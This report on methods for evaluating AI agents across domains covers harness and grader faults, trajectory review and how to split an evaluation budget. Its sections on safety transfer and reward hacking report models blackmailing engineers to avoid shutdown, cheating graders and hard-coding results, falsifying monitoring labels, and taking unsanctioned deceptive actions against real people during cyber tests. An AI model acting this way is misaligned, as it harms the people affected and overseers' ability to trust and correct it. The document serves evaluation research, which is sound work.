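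A complete set of controls takes a lot of work to build and run. A task that spans three domains needs eight versions: each of the three parts with only its own tools, each part with all the tools, the combined task without conflicts, and the full task. The single parts are shorter and cheaper to run, but each needs correct inputs and its own grader.

To explain a particular failure, an evaluator can run the controls for that task alone, but should also repeat the full task because the agent may have failed by chance. To measure how much combining domains lowers success in general, the evaluator should run controls on a random sample of all tasks. Choosing only tasks that the agent has already failed would exaggerate the effect.

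## Testing whether safe behaviour carries from one domain to another

A company whose agent has behaved safely with airline customers may next want it to handle expense claims. The evaluator then has to decide whether to repeat the safety tests or assume the agent will behave as it did before. Repeating them takes a lot of work, because each domain needs its own forbidden actions and a grader that recognises them. The assumption has some support when the danger stays the same and only the tools change, but much less when the kind of danger changes, or when the first test was a conversation and the agent will now take actions.

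### The same danger with different tools

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) compares defences against multi-turn attacks on agents. The researchers set up every defence using the same 55 file-system tasks, then tested it without further adjustment in eight other environments, including a database, a code-hosting site and an online shop. Attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time against undefended agents and 15.9% to 33.6% of the time against agents using a defence called MAGE. The paper's own method, ReDiR, had the lowest attack success rate in nearly every combination of model and environment.

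A defence developed on files also helped in other environments. But with MAGE, at least 15% of attacks still succeeded, a rate few companies would consider safe. The experiment measures how much a defence helps in each environment, not whether an agent that is safe with files will also be safe in a shop.

BLINDSPOT is more relevant to that question because its rates of unsafe actions differed far less between domains than between models. With hostile users like the ones in that test, a model's behaviour in one domain seems to give a fair idea of its behaviour in another.

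### What one safety score predicts about another

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another. They ran each of four benchmarks once on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' runs and labels them safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user requests it. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to support a conclusion, but 18 have results on all three other benchmarks.

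Those three benchmarks rank the models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89 out of 1) and the second-worst InjecAgent score (0.32). In R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its good AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. Its InjecAgent score is also uncertain, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. The score could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74 depending on how the invalid outputs are counted.

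The researchers compared rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For the 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm and the share of harmless R-Judge records recognised as harmless was +0.02. An earlier comparison of seven models had given −0.64, but this apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety could easily have been chance. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 give a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

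Another problem with R-Judge's official score is that it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless runs, because it is an F1 score for the "unsafe" label. A program that labelled every run unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell harmless runs from unsafe ones to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, to see whether the safety scores mostly reflect general capability. Models with higher MMLU scores were better at separating safe from unsafe records in R-Judge (a correlation of +0.71 across 20 models, when both kinds of record count equally). But MMLU scores were only weakly correlated with the share of safe records that models recognised as safe (+0.16). How much R-Judge measures capability therefore depends on which of its scores is used.

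The researchers then compared the safety scores with three kinds of behaviour from outside the four benchmarks: success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Models with higher combined scores on the knowledge tests tended to succeed at more of the retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models) but also to blackmail and leak more (−0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour across 21 models). When newer models were added, for a total of 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. That change could be due to chance, but neither −0.44 nor −0.16 would justify treating a more capable model as safer.

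The table shows how well each safety score predicts the three behaviours after adjusting for the knowledge tests. Each figure is a correlation across 19 to 21 models, with a 95% interval from resampling the companies that made them.

| Safety score | Retail task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
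| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance has an interval that excludes zero. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm with tools and jailbreak resistance without, so this is another case of the same danger in two settings. The result is somewhat fragile because two models lacked an AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

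The other eight intervals are so wide that they are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. For the blackmail scenarios, the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The study does establish that the choice of model can depend on which of these benchmarks is used. The benchmarks differ in their tools and graders as well as in the danger they test, so the study can't show which of these differences matters most.

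### From conversation to action

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, without giving it any tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent based on the same model will do. A questionnaire states the morally important fact directly and often supplies a short list of possible answers, whereas an agent may have to find that fact among hundreds of emails. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

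Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. They also cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on misalignment that arises when models learn to exploit their graders in training. After the researchers applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, so a chat-only test would have missed the misbehaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how large the gap between chat and agentic behaviour generally is.

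Anthropic found a similar gap in its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It attributes the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents.

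The same paper also has some of the best evidence that safe behaviour can carry over from chat to agentic tasks. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma itself, but its average rate of misbehaviour in three agentic tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate fell only to 19%.

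The team also reduced the rate to about 1% by training on scenarios similar to the tests, but this took about 28 times as much text, and the model did worse on a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Two models can both score near-perfectly on the same safety test and still behave quite differently elsewhere. An evaluator should ask whether the developer trained the model on anything resembling the test and, if so, give a good score much less weight.

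After this progress on blackmail, researchers at Anthropic looked for other kinds of harm in a wide range of simulated workplaces. They found models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems, and coaching whistleblowers. A test for blackmail alone would not detect these harms, but these cases don't show that the models that had stopped blackmailing were the ones that misbehaved here.

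*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the gap between conversation and action by testing a model twice with the same prompts and safety policies, once with working tools and once without. Since only the tools differ, a model that refuses a forbidden transfer in conversation and then makes it with the tools can't have misunderstood the rule. The study covers only one financial task, transferring funds. Running the same comparison in several domains could show whether the gap is similar in all of them.

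### How often agents exploit the grader

Exploiting the grader is a safety problem as well as a measurement problem, because the agent does something it has reason to know its user doesn't want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, shows how much the rate can depend on the tasks. OpenAI's o3 exploited the grader in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, but in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks. In one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. Someone who had tested o3 only on HCAST might reasonably have concluded that the problem was rare.

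METR suggests several reasons for the difference. In RE-Bench, the agent could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they used a different harness. None of these is really a difference in subject matter, so two suites within one domain could differ just as much.

METR also searched for cheating differently in the two suites. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. The more thorough reading on RE-Bench probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if METR missed almost all the cheating on HCAST. In a check on a different model's runs, the flagging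 method found four of the five known cases of cheating.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. After one exploit, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" each time. A model's ability to recognise cheating in conversation is therefore weak evidence that it won't cheat.

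The o3 figures are now dated, but newer models have the same problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's estimated time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time) ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

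METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. This figure can't be compared directly with o3's 0.7%, which is a share of all runs rather than successful runs.

Reading an agent's reasoning helps find these runs but isn't sufficient. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of such episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A reviewer who looked only for such rationales would have missed the other 28% of episodes.

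### When agents act outside the test

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to try to get it approved. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

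The agents' task was a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. A grader that checks only whether an agent found the data would not record what the agent did to strangers along the way. AISI discovered the behaviour because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it then reviewed the full set of runs. Without that alert and review, the failure might not have appeared in the results. The ranges tested one domain in depth, and they brought out a serious failure that a suite of short, easy tasks probably would not have.

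Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. However, the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

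The conditions were unusual too. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But other agents went outside those limits even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real, or how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

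Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing series of such disclosures, and reports that some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded. All of these incidents occurred in cybersecurity evaluations, where the task itself involves breaking into systems. AISI's figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the same models would overstep while booking flights. The models might still overstep there, since AISI thinks that persistence on a very hard task contributed to the behaviour, and hard tasks occur in every domain.

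### Scoring scope and side effects in every domain

AISI's experience suggests that an evaluator should check in every run whether the agent succeeded, whether it stayed within its permissions, and what it changed that the task didn't require. A separate safety suite can't replace these checks, because the tasks where an agent is likely to overstep may be in the capability suite.

To compare domains, the evaluator can build the same temptation into each one. In each example below, the agent has access to something it has no permission to use or change.

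| Domain | What the agent could misuse | What the grader should check besides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Airline support | A second payment card stored in the customer's profile | All payments and reservations, including those the request didn't mention |
| Code repair | The tests that will grade the repair | Every changed file, and any data leaving the machine |
| Expense claims | A manager's login in a shared file | Logins used, approvals given and messages sent |

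The prompt should state the limits clearly enough that nobody can later dispute whether the agent broke them. Some tasks should be very hard, or impossible by legitimate means, and reporting failure should be an acceptable answer. If an agent solves every airline task easily, the evaluator doesn't learn what it does when it gets stuck. For the impossible tasks, the evaluator should score only whether the agent stayed within its limits and reported the problem honestly.

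Evaluators should distinguish between an agent that declined to overstep, one that tried and failed, and one that never encountered the temptation. AgentHarm scores a refusal and a failed attempt as equally safe, but a more capable version of the agent that failed might succeed. Runs in which the agent gave up before reaching the temptation provide no evidence about its restraint, so evaluators should leave them out of the rate.

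A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. An agent that oversteps in one run out of 35, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's test, would complete 30 independent runs without an incident about 40% of the time. Thirty clean runs in a domain are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. If a single incident could do serious damage, the evaluator needs to do many more runs or restrict what the agent can access.

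The restrictions also matter during the test. AISI is adding tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. The monitoring can also supply the record of side effects needed for grading.

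## Telling an agent's failure from a fault in the test

Every domain in a suite brings its own tools, data and grader, and a fault in any of them can count against the agent. If each domain independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious unnoticed fault, a benchmark with one domain is probably sound, but a suite with ten has about a 65% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the rebooking tool in an airline domain doesn't work, for example, every agent scores badly on airline tasks, and people may wrongly conclude from the results that agents in general are bad at airline work.

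Kapoor and colleagues ran into many such faults while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine models and nine benchmarks in four domains. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Before the team had a common system, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Some harnesses failed without an error message, which lowered scores. Several stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface. Some companies replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice. The team left a fifth domain, cybersecurity, for later because it was difficult to integrate.

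### How much a score depends on the set-up

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks with 24 domains into a shared harness to test what happens to published scores. They evaluated 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. For each capability benchmark, they tested two models that already had published scores and four newer ones. They kept each benchmark's success rule but gave all the models the same general prompt, tool-call format, error handling and 20-step limit.

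Scores moved a long way in both directions, as these examples show.

| Test | Model | Published score (%) | Shared harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
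| τ²-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2 | 85.1 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 69.3 |

The original AgentBench harness required models to write their actions as text, which a program parsed. The new harness uses structured tool calls, which caused fewer parsing failures. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain on database tasks to this change.

The reversal on τ-bench's retail tasks is harder to explain. After reading some of the trajectories, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short tool calls that worked, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its calls or broke the required format. But GPT-4o's airline score rose from 35.2% to 44.0% in the same harness. The step limit is also an unlikely cause, because GPT-4o's retail runs averaged only 9.5 steps.

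GPT-3.5-Turbo also beat three much newer models on the retail tasks: DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7%), Qwen3-235B (31.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash (24.4%). It seems very unlikely to be better at customer service than all three, so a more plausible explanation is a fault in how the team moved the retail tasks, or a poor fit between the harness and some models.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the harness, because the team also rebuilt some of the tools and environments. In web shopping, for example, they replaced a simulated browser with three functions for finding and choosing products. This change probably explains much of Llama 2's rise from 5.6% to 54.9%.

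One of the paper's case studies comes closer to isolating the harness's effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the current headmistress of the school a football coach had attended. In the original harness, it identified the coach but answered "I do not know" after using three of its 20 steps. The prompt had supplied those words as a fallback, and the harness accepted any plain text as a final answer.

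In the shared harness, the model could finish only by calling a special answer tool. With the same search tools and live web, it kept looking and found the right name. The prompts and memory handling also differed, so the case doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Failures caused by limits and formats

Zhu and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures of the four newer models into six categories. A run could get several labels, so the percentages are shares of labels, not runs. Faulty reasoning was the most common label for Qwen3-235B (71.6%), Gemini 3 Flash (52.1%) and GPT-5-mini (49.2%). For DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common was parsing failure (37.8%), where the model's output broke the required format, followed by faulty reasoning (31.8%).

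Reaching the step limit accounted for 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failure labels and 24.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in finishing long tasks, but the limit they chose partly determined how many runs failed this way. A run that was one step from the answer and a run that was repeating itself get the same label.

The mix of failures varied between benchmarks as well as between models, and the step limit mattered more in some domains than in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged about 20 steps on web browsing, knowledge-graph queries, lateral-thinking puzzles and the search benchmark BrowseComp, so most of those runs probably reached the limit. It averaged fewer than four steps on single-turn function calls.

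Parsing failures and the step limit together make up about 62% of DeepSeek-V3.2's labels. Neither necessarily means that the model lacked the skill a task was meant to test. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would have to rerun some of the failed tasks with a higher step limit and a format the model handles well.

The labels are also uncertain. The study compared its model judge with people on 300 runs and found almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.95), but that check covered the grading of results, not the causes of failure.

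### Web pages that change or refuse to load

Live websites add another source of failures. Zhu and colleagues ran two retrieval tests in the shared harness, each on both the live web and saved copies of web pages. The first test, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), consists of questions that need several searches. In the second, from MultiAgentBench, a team of agents proposes a research idea.

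| Test | Model | Live web (%) | Saved pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |

Some failures on live websites were not the agent's fault. In one task, the agent had to name the current headmaster of a British school, but the school's website blocked every request. Other sites named his successor, who had not yet started. With saved copies of the school's pages, the agent could tell the two men apart and answered correctly.

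But saving pages also made the tasks easier. The team collected pages from sources known to contain the answers and shortened the text. In one comparison, a live Wikipedia page had about 13,000 characters and opened with menus, while a prepared record from another source had 176 characters. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against using the gains to measure how much an unreliable web lowers scores.

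Saved pages can also hide faults in the questions. One question asks about the mayor of a fighter's "hometown". The expected answer is based on Rochester, New York, but the agent failed because live search results led it to Endicott. Zhu and colleagues blame a mismatch with the search index. The question's ambiguity seems a better explanation, and the saved pages led the agent to the expected reading.

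In another task, the agent had to name China's richest billionaire in April 2025. An outdated snippet on the live web led it to the wrong person, while a saved record led it to the expected answer, Zhang Yiming. The agent passed with that answer, but the record's text, as printed in the paper, puts Zhang second on a wealth ranking, so it didn't establish that the answer was right.

### A broken harness can make an agent look safe

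Agent-SafetyBench was the seventh benchmark that Zhu and colleagues moved into their harness. Its score is the percentage of interactions that a grader classifies as safe. With the same tasks and scoring rules, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 31.2 to 21.0 after the move, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 37.3 to 22.9.

Zhu and colleagues suspect, from the trajectories they read, that the original harness blocked unsafe actions by accident. If a model attempted a dangerous action but formatted the tool call incorrectly, nothing happened, and the run could count as safe. The new harness let more of the calls work. AgentHarm's scores have a similar weakness.

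The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no count of the unsafe calls each harness blocked. An evaluator could test it by recording every attempted call, including failed ones, and comparing them between harnesses. Without such a record, agents in a broad suite may appear to behave best in the domain with the least reliable tools.

### What reading the trajectories adds

Kapoor and colleagues found faults in both directions when they examined agents' trajectories as well as the scores on their leaderboard. They used Docent, a tool in which language models search trajectories for behaviour that a researcher describes, and checked a sample of the results by hand. Their main analysis covered 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks: AssistantBench, whose questions require web research; SciCode, which tests scientific programming; and CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce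 published results.

Some scores were too high. In eight AssistantBench cases, agents found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face or in a research paper. In SciCode and CORE-Bench, some agents hard-coded plausible results to get past the tests. A τ-bench harness from the benchmark's official repository also gave agents worked examples taken from the test. The team discovered this after paying for the runs and had to exclude them.

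Other scores were too low. Agents in AssistantBench are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. So some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the grader scored the explanation as an answer.

Reading the trajectories was also how the team found the bookings on the wrong credit card mentioned earlier.

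Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or missing software, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks. These obstacles may not have caused all of these failures. In SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run contained a failed tool call, including the runs that succeeded. An evaluator needs to know how often an obstacle appears in successful runs before blaming it for the failed ones.

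Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that no score is credible unless someone analyzes the agent's logs. People use scores to decide whether to deploy an agent, which makes sense only if the score reflects the agent's ability, that ability carries over to real work, and the agent doesn't do serious harm along the way. The final result of a run can't establish any of these conditions.

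Their main evidence comes from 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks, which the same group also used in a separate study of reliability. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, and in eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had database, tool or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

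The method partly explains the size of that rise. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents almost never solved, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if the tasks were hard rather than faulty. A separate audit by Amazon researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered after finishing their own, is better evidence of faults. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. Most of the faults therefore seem real, although the two audits disagree about nine tasks.

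The trajectories also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the remaining tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer kept pressing for an exception.

Better benchmarks probably wouldn't make all this reading unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut, and the SWE-bench audits described earlier suggest that even years of work on one benchmark leave many faults. An agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has sometimes still succeeded, but an agent that looked up a benchmark's answers has shown little about how it will handle questions with unpublished answers.

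People can't read thousands of long trajectories, and the models they use to help also make mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find faulty airline tasks, it found 23 of the 25 on the researchers' own list but also flagged 12 that they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. The researchers had made their list after seeing a first set of model judgements, which may have increased the agreement.

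At these error rates, a model is useful for choosing which tasks people should examine. If it made the final decision, it would classify many real agent mistakes as faults in the test.

### One harness for everything, or the best one for each domain

A shared harness lets an evaluator compare models using the same tools. The results still depend partly on how well each model fits the harness. A poor fit can look like a lack of skill, as with DeepSeek-V3.2's parsing failures and the odd retail results.

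A harness made for one domain usually gets better results from a model than a general one. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general harness with specialised ones, using the same models. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Even within a domain, the best harness can depend on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models with SeeAct. Developers also tune models to work with their own products. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a failure in an open-source harness may therefore not occur in the product that customers use.

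A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should test it in the harness that will be deployed. If the company is comparing two products, it should test each in its own harness, since it will be buying the model and harness together. The company won't learn which model is better from this comparison, but it probably doesn't need to know.

A shared harness is better for comparing models, or for checking whether a model is worse in one domain than another. With separate harnesses, a low score in law might only mean that little work has gone into the legal one. Rerunning a sample of tasks from every domain in a second harness is still worthwhile, as ShellBench did on a larger scale with five harnesses. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish both sets of results. If a type of failure disappears, it comes from the combination of model and harness and shouldn't count as a general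 weakness of the model.

### Triage for a failed run

When a run fails, the evaluator should check the environment, the grader and the harness before blaming the agent. A fault in any of the three can produce a trajectory that looks like bad reasoning.

| Check | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Could anyone have completed the task with the agent's tools and data? | A known solution fails at the same point when someone repeats it with those tools |
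| Grader | Was the agent's result acceptable? | An expert who hasn't seen the grade accepts the result |
| Harness | Did the software around the model prevent success? | The agent succeeds consistently when one setting changes, such as the step limit |
| Agent | Where did the agent go wrong? | At an identifiable step, it had the information and a working tool but made the wrong choice |

An error message from the environment isn't enough to excuse the agent, because it may have had another way to get the information. The evaluator should repeat the known solution soon after the run, before any live pages change, and keep a copy of everything the tools returned. If customers will send the agent to websites that block it, the failure is still worth reporting, but as a problem with web access.

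A reference solution can also pass when a tool is broken. τ-bench's grader computes the expected final database by running the reference solution's actions with the same tools. If the upgrade tool changes the price but not the cabin, the expected database and the one the solution produces contain the same wrong booking, so they match. To find the fault, someone needs to check whether the booking is what the customer wanted.

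To check the grader, the expert should first review the request, the rules and the final result without seeing the expected answer. This makes it easier to notice a second reasonable interpretation, as with the fighter's hometown. If the expert accepts the result, the evaluator should correct the task or its grader and then regrade every agent's runs.

Signs of a fault in the harness include conflicting instructions, tool calls that the software couldn't parse, and a run that stopped at a limit. If a run stopped at a limit, the evaluator should read the last few steps. If the agent was still finding new information, it may have needed more time. If it was repeating the same search, a higher limit probably won't help. Either way, telling a real improvement from luck takes several runs with the old limit and several with the new one.

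**Agent.** After ruling out the other causes, the evaluator still has to find the agent's mistake. If an airline agent reads that a ticket is basic economy, has a policy in its prompt against changing such tickets, and changes the flight anyway, the failure is the agent's. If there is no such step, it is more honest to label the failure "unresolved" than "reasoning error".

Kirgis and colleagues use a different order when they search for faulty tasks. They first check whether the agent clearly broke the policy or ignored the customer's instructions, and stop if it did. This is quick and keeps agents from getting credit for bad runs, but it can miss a fault in the test when the agent also made a mistake. Anyone repairing a benchmark should therefore complete all four checks.

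After fixing a fault, the evaluator should rerun the affected tasks for every agent, including those that passed. Deleting the failed runs instead would automatically raise the scores, and some passing runs may have benefited from the same fault.

Few evaluators can examine every failure, so it is best to start with tasks that almost every agent fails, or that strong agents fail more often than weak ones. Kirgis and colleagues used these patterns as warning signs. They won't reveal a grader that is too lenient, so the evaluator should also read some passing runs and a random sample of ordinary failures from each domain.

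Reading ten random failures per domain is a reasonable start. If faults in the test caused a fifth of a domain's failures, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one such failure. Barke and colleagues needed 20 to 24 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, reading ten failures and five passes in each of ten domains would take 50 to 60 hours, not counting reruns.

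## Dividing a budget between domains, tasks and repeat runs

Reading trajectories takes hours that an evaluator could otherwise spend building another domain or writing more tasks. The best way to divide a budget depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Spreading runs over many domains is a good way to find a fairly common failure when nobody knows where it occurs. Finding a rare failure in a domain that already causes concern takes many runs in that domain. Estimating an agent's average success rate calls for a balance between the number of domains and the number of runs in each.

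### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of the runs in a domain, and the grader or a reader notices it with probability g when it occurs. Each run then reveals the failure with probability p·g, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p·g)^n. Multiplying these probabilities over all the domains gives the chance that the whole test misses the failure. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

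1 − ∏ (1 − p·g)^n

where ∏ stands for the product over the domains, each with its own p, g and n.

The table applies this to 200 runs and ten domains, assuming that someone notices every failure that occurs (g = 1).

| Failure | 20 runs in each domain | All 200 runs in one domain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs in one domain, nobody knows which | 64% | 10%, if the evaluator picks the domain at random |
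| 0.5% of runs in one domain, nobody knows which | Under 10% | 6%, if the evaluator picks the domain at random |
| 0.5% of runs in one known domain | Under 10% | 63%, in that domain |
| 0.5% of runs in every domain | 63% | 63% |

If a failure occurs in only one of ten domains, an evaluator who puts all 200 runs into a domain picked at random has a 90% chance of picking the wrong one. In the right domain, 200 runs will almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs 5% of the time. When the evaluator knows which domain to test, concentrating the runs there makes a rare failure more than six times as likely to appear as it would be if the runs were spread across all ten. If the failure occurs at the same rate in every domain, the way the runs are divided between domains doesn't change the chance of seeing it.

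Both designs will probably miss a rare failure in an unknown domain. The evaluator would need 200 runs in every domain, or 2,000 in total, for a 63% chance of finding it.

A better grader can help as much as more runs. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs and the grader detects it only half the time, the chance of finding it with 20 runs per domain falls from 64% to 40%. Making up the difference takes 40 runs per domain, and extra runs don't help at all if the grader can't detect the failure. This favours testing fewer domains in more depth, because a detailed grader costs less to build for one domain than for ten.

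### Measuring an average across domains

The detection formula includes only the number of runs, but every new domain also needs an environment, data and a grader. This setup work matters a lot when estimating an agent's average success rate.

Suppose a suite has m domains with n tasks each, and the agent attempts each task once. Let σ_b² be the variance of the agent's true success rate between domains, and σ_w² the variance of its results within a domain. The variance of the suite's average is

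σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

Adding tasks to existing domains shrinks only the second term. Even an unlimited number of tasks can't make up for having too few domains.

If a domain costs c_d to set up and each task costs c_t, the best number of tasks per domain is

n = √((c_d/c_t)(σ_w²/σ_b²))

The formula comes from minimizing the product of the variance and the total cost, m(c_d + n·c_t). In that product, the term σ_b²·c_t·n grows with n, the term σ_w²·c_d/n shrinks, and the other terms don't depend on n. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when they are equal, and solving for n gives the formula.

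Suppose a domain takes 40 hours to set up and a task takes 2 hours to write and check. The agent succeeds on about 60% of tasks overall, and its success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between domains. Then σ_b² is 0.01 and σ_w² is 0.23. The formula gives about 21 tasks per domain, so 20 domains take 1,640 hours. The table compares this with other ways to divide about the same number of hours.

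| Domains | Tasks in each | Hours | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,640 | 10.1 |
| 13 | 40 | 1,560 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,640 | 3.2 |
| 27 | 10 | 1,620 | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1 | 1,638 | 7.8 |

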